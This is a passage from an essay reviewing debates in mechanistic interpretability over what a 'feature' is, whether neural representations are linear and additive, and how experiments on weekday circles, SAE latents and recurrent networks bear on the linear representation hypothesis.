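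Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by editing the stored vector and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They first looked for a separate linear subspace for each symbol's position, then looked for one for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and finally tried edits scaled by position. The table gives the success rates.

| Length of the activation vector | Single symbols | Pairs of symbols | Scaled by position |
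|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The scaled edits work at every size, including sizes where the linear edits also work, so their success alone doesn't prove that a code is nonlinear. The evidence for a nonlinear code comes from the two smallest networks, where only the scaled edits work. The search for linear subspaces succeeded on a small network of a different design, which makes it less likely that the search fails just because a network is small.

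The smallest network had to distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position using 48 numbers, and linear solutions appeared as the networks had more numbers to use. Language models also have more features to represent than dimensions, which is why they use superposition, so the result may be relevant to them, but it doesn't show that they use this code. It does refute the strong claim that neural networks learn only linear representations.

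### Representations that add and effects that don't

Later work on manifolds in large language models has often assumed that features combine by addition, without testing it. Bhalla and colleagues model activation vectors as sums of points on manifolds, but say they are not claiming that real networks work this way. Modell's method starts from a similar assumption.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026), Ma, Mei and Sala tested whether the effects of SAE latents on a model's output add up. This is close to the claim about addition and easily confused with it, but it is a different question. They removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents for a prompt, measured how the output changed, and calculated how much of the variation a sum of the individual effects failed to explain.

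The unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often small. In the main comparison, which covered six tasks in each of three models, it was typically about 1.5% to 8%. It was usually larger in earlier layers and reached 32% in one case.

These results are compatible with mathematical linearity. In this experiment, the latents' contributions to the activation vector add by construction, so any non-additive effect must come from later computation. For example, a neuron might output the amount by which x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, and zero otherwise. Its output is zero when one input is 1 and the other is 0, but 0.5 when both are 1. The joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects even though the representation is an exact sum. Networks need nonlinear steps like this to compute whether two features are both present.

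For the same reason, small residuals don't prove that the network composes features by addition. Comparing the latents with arbitrary directions is more informative. Ma and colleagues rotated the latents' contributions within the subspace they spanned, keeping their total the same. The original latents had more nearly additive effects than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and task, though sometimes by a tiny margin. This suggests that the SAE's directions suit the later computation better than arbitrary ones do.

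The effects of steering were much less additive. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B, spread over 16 layers, and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam-style questions. Summing the individual effects left about 64% of the variation unexplained, and the predicted ranking of the combinations had a correlation of only 0.59 with the real one. Including interactions between pairs raised the correlation to 0.78 but left 39% of the variation unexplained.

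## Should researchers settle what a feature is before they experiment?

Olah's note is almost entirely about definitions, but its history and closing remarks suggest that researchers don't have to settle them before they experiment. Anthropic's team published a confusing definition in 2022 and realized how unclear it was only after Engels and colleagues' experiment on weekday circles. Olah ends by writing that definitions "can and should change and be fluid in research", and recommends *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He adds that imperfect theories can still be productive, and that it may be a long time before anyone knows the right way to think about these questions.

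In Lakatos's book, students in a classroom discuss the claim that for polyhedra, or solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response is to say that the hollow cube isn't a proper polyhedron and tighten the definition to exclude it. Another is to ask which property of ordinary solids the proof relied on. The second response teaches the class more, and nobody could have made it before someone thought of the hollow cube.

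The weekday circle played a similar role in interpretability. Olah responded to it by asking what interpretability research had been relying on, and answered that it was addition and scaling. He could have protected the claim that features are one-dimensional by declaring the circle to be seven features. His note therefore revises the definition in response to a result. It supports asking researchers to say which claim a result bears on, which is a more modest demand than asking them to define a feature first.

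### The case for sharper terms

Two days after Olah's note appeared, Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argued that vagueness was causing harm. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, partly on SAEs, and was writing in a personal capacity. He divided the linear representation hypothesis into a weak form, in which networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and a strong form, in which they represent all or the vast majority that way. He thought the evidence supported the weak form well. But finding more directions did little to establish the strong form, because researchers were using methods that find directions.

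Smith asks how many features are linear, while Olah asks what "linear" means. Smith wrote in a footnote that Olah's broader definition would not significantly change most of his own arguments.

One of those arguments applies to another item in Anthropic's July 2024 update. Olah points out there that an SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections. He estimates at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, and infers that probably at least a hundred times more features remain to be found. Smith objects to this kind of inference, which works only if a network has to devote a direction to everything it has learned.

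The alternative is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. Suppose a chess program chooses one move over another because it searched through thousands of positions and the first move did better on average. The program may not store the reason for that choice anywhere. It might also move its knights correctly without any component that represents the rule for moving them. Smith doubts that language models contain a literal search of this kind, and uses the example only to show that a system can compute something without representing it explicitly. A researcher who assumes that all knowledge takes the form of features would have no reason to look for tacit representation.

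Vague hypotheses are also hard to refute. In the discussion that followed, Smith remarked that evidence can at least count against the strong hypothesis, while people can rescue a vaguer one by loosening what "feature" means. For instance, the strong version seems to predict that SAEs will converge on one true set of features once they are large and well tuned enough. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even from toy models.

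Smith later judged that the post had been too cautious, and that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". His main reason is a regress. If a network understands dogs by activating a dog feature, we still need to know how the feature understands dogs. This is a good objection to the idea that a catalogue of labelled features would fully explain a network, but it doesn't address whether features are directions. Smith says it is more defensible to claim that directions are the network's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them, though he is sceptical of that too. He also wishes he had separated the versions of the claim more clearly.

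The word "feature" is also ambiguous. In the post *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, Smith describes three uses. A feature can be an attribute of the input, such as a text being in English. It can also be the pattern of activity that a network uses to represent that attribute, or an entry in an SAE's dictionary, which researchers hope corresponds to such a pattern. He proposes keeping "feature" for the first two and calling the dictionary entry an "SAE latent", as his team had done in its report on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs.

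The weekday circle shows why this helps. Asked how many weekday features GPT-2 Small has, someone who counts patterns of activity would say one, the circle, while someone who counts dictionary entries would give the number of latents in the cluster. They would seem to disagree about the network when they were only counting different things. Calling the entries "features" also assumes that the SAE has succeeded, which is usually what the experiment is meant to test.

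The word "feature" still refers to both the attribute and the pattern. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that interpretability researchers use the standard terms for this distinction from philosophy of mind. The content of a representation is what it is about, and its vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the content. For example, a point on a circle in activation space can be the vehicle for the content "It is Tuesday."

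Olah's two claims are about vehicles. The days of the week run in a loop, but a network could still give each day its own direction at right angles to the others, and the vehicle would then have no calendar order. Only an experiment can show which arrangement a network has learned. The distinction therefore keeps us from inferring the shape of the representation from the shape of the subject matter, but it doesn't answer Olah's question.

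A further ambiguity concerns addition. Lucius Bushnaq, in *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis*, separates three assumptions that people often make together: each feature is a single number, a linear function can approximately read it from the activation vector, and the activation vector is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its own vector. The last assumption doesn't follow from the others. Suppose a layer stores a rectangle's length and width as (length, width), so that a rectangle of 3 by 2 has the vector (3, 2). Later layers use the length, the width and also length plus width, which a linear function can read off as 5. If all three count as features, with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their sum is

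3(1, 0) + 2(0, 1) + 5(1, 1) = (8, 7)

which is not the vector we started with. If only length and width count, the sum is correct. Whether this layer passes Olah's test of Composition as Addition thus depends on whether a quantity that the network uses, but doesn't store separately, is a feature. No measurement of the activations alone can settle that. Here a definition really does have to come before the verdict, although it doesn't have to come before the experiment.

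### The case for letting experiments lead

Research on features has come a long way without a satisfactory definition of them. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Someone on the discussion site LessWrong rightly objected, in a post titled *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, that this only raises the question of what such a network would dedicate a neuron to. But this is the kind of imperfection Olah thought could be productive. The toy models that demonstrated superposition didn't need an answer, because the researchers chose the features themselves and fed them in as inputs.

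Others in the debate on LessWrong argued that the field lacked the concepts needed for a good definition. The theory of superposition predicts that features should have nearly orthogonal directions, but it doesn't predict which features should be close to which. If someone rebuilt a language model's activations from a complete list of its features and the inputs on which each is active, but placed the directions at random, the days of the week would no longer be in calendar order, although Mistral 7B relies on that order to do arithmetic with them. A table of the angles between every pair of directions would restore the order, but for millions of features it would be about as hard to understand as the network itself.

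It is not clear what should fill the gap. There might be a separate explanation for each shape, a general theory of arrangement to put on top of superposition, or a new theory that replaces superposition and also explains why SAEs work as well as they do. Researchers could look for it in four ways:

- train more and larger SAEs and study whatever seems odd about their latents
- search language models directly for shapes such as circles
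- reverse-engineer toy networks for which the right answer is known
- work on the theory directly

The argument's proponents were least confident in the last of these, because new concepts may come more easily to people who are also doing one of the others. For example, it became much easier to explain what superposition leaves out after researchers found the weekday circle. Researchers can check their answers in toy networks, but the lessons may not carry over to language models.

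The history of one toy network suggests how little a definition can help on its own. Asked what a feature is, interpretability researchers often say that it is a basic unit of the computation that the network performs. That sounds precise. Yet researchers who studied a small network for clock arithmetic needed three attempts to say what one of its layers was computing. They first concluded that it multiplied sines and cosines together, which fitted when they checked every possible input, but they couldn't explain how the layer did it. Later work suggested that it used the identity

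xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximated the two squares with straight segments. They finally found that the layer was approximating an integral. At each stage they had the same definition of a feature, and it was further investigation of networks that changed the answer.

There may also be no single right answer to find. A post on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, makes this point with a network that names the object in a picture, which is always a red or blue egg or cube. To put numbers on it, suppose that a layer stores colour as 1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape as 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg:

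- red cube = (1, 1)
- red egg = (1, −1)
- blue cube = (−1, 1)
- blue egg = (−1, −1)

We can describe this layer with two features, redness and cubeness, or with four, one for each kind of object. Both descriptions reproduce the vectors exactly. The two-feature description needs two numbers for every picture, while the four-feature description needs only one active feature at a time, so an SAE penalised for using many latents may learn the four-feature one. If there are only twenty pictures, we could also use twenty features, one for each. Real pictures differ in small ways, such as a furry or slightly translucent surface, and a dictionary with an entry for every picture would capture those differences too. As an SAE's dictionary grows, its description might change from two features to four and then to twenty, while the network stays the same.

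Each description has its uses. Redness and cubeness may be closest to the variables the network uses. Sorting objects into four kinds makes testing easier, because if the network treats all blue eggs alike, we can check each kind instead of every picture. Even one feature per item can be right when a network has memorised facts, such as the birthdays of celebrities.

The two descriptions can also be compared by what they predict. With the numbers above, subtracting (2, 0) turns a red cube into a blue cube and a red egg into a blue egg. The two-feature description predicts this, while the four-feature description only allows it, because four unrelated directions could have pointed anywhere. A researcher can make that edit and check whether the network's answers change as predicted for both shapes. This can provide evidence for one description over the other before anyone has settled what a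 feature is. Similarly, in the Othello work, switching from "black" to "mine" made a seemingly nonlinear board representation linear, and an edit then confirmed that the new description was useful. Anyone who presents a counterexample to linearity should therefore check whether another choice of features would remove it.

Williams and colleagues argue for a similar pluralism, drawing on the philosophy of science. Biologists explain life in terms of organisms, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real. But when a larger SAE splits one latent into several more specific ones, interpretability researchers tend to treat the split as a defect. Williams and colleagues reply that it is a defect only if a network has one true decomposition, which nobody has shown. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour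 and intervene.

They also concede that philosophy of interpretability done without any experiments "may be a non-starter". Their best example of useful conceptual work began with experiments. Several teams had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in a language model's activations, and one team described this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide what it does. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and tested whether changing the activations changed the model's outputs. The sharper definition of belief came after the first experiments and improved the next ones, much as Olah's definition did.

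### How researchers use the terms now

Engels and colleagues wrote in 2025 that discussion of their draft had led to "a consensus" on splitting the linear representation hypothesis into two parts. Later papers suggest that the consensus was narrower. Bhalla and colleagues, writing in April 2026, still take the hypothesis to mean that each concept has a single direction, so they place curved manifolds outside its scope. Yet the model they propose instead, in which activation vectors are sums of points on manifolds, keeps Olah's condition about addition but doesn't require his condition about intensity. They also write in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and that it may not survive as the right name.

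In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field from November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues define "feature" more flexibly, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. They deliberately leave the mathematical form open, so a direction, a circle or a more complicated surface can qualify, and researchers can agree that something is a feature before they know its shape. But researchers also have to intervene to show the causal effect, because reading a property from the activations with a probe doesn't establish one.

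A few pages later, however, the review defines the linear representation hypothesis in terms of single directions, with weak and strong forms for which it cites Smith. Whether a weekday circle counts as evidence against the hypothesis still depends on whose version one has in mind:

| Source | What the hypothesis requires | Does a weekday circle count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues (2022) | Each feature has one direction, and features add | Yes, if read literally |
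| Olah, in Anthropic's 2024 update | Features add, and scale with intensity | No |
| Smith, weak form | Some or many features are directions | No |
| Smith, strong form | All or the vast majority of features are directions | Only slightly, unless such circles are common |
| Engels and colleagues | Features lie along lines, and activations are sparse sums of them | Yes, but only against the first part |
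| Bhalla and colleagues | Each concept has one direction, and concepts add | Yes |
| Barez and colleagues, strong form | Directions are the best representation of every concept | Yes |

The review by Barez and colleagues shows the problem with this. It lists as counterexamples both the circles found by Engels and colleagues and the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, which stored a symbol's position as the length of a vector. On Olah's definitions, only the recurrent networks are evidence against linearity, which he considers the more important claim.
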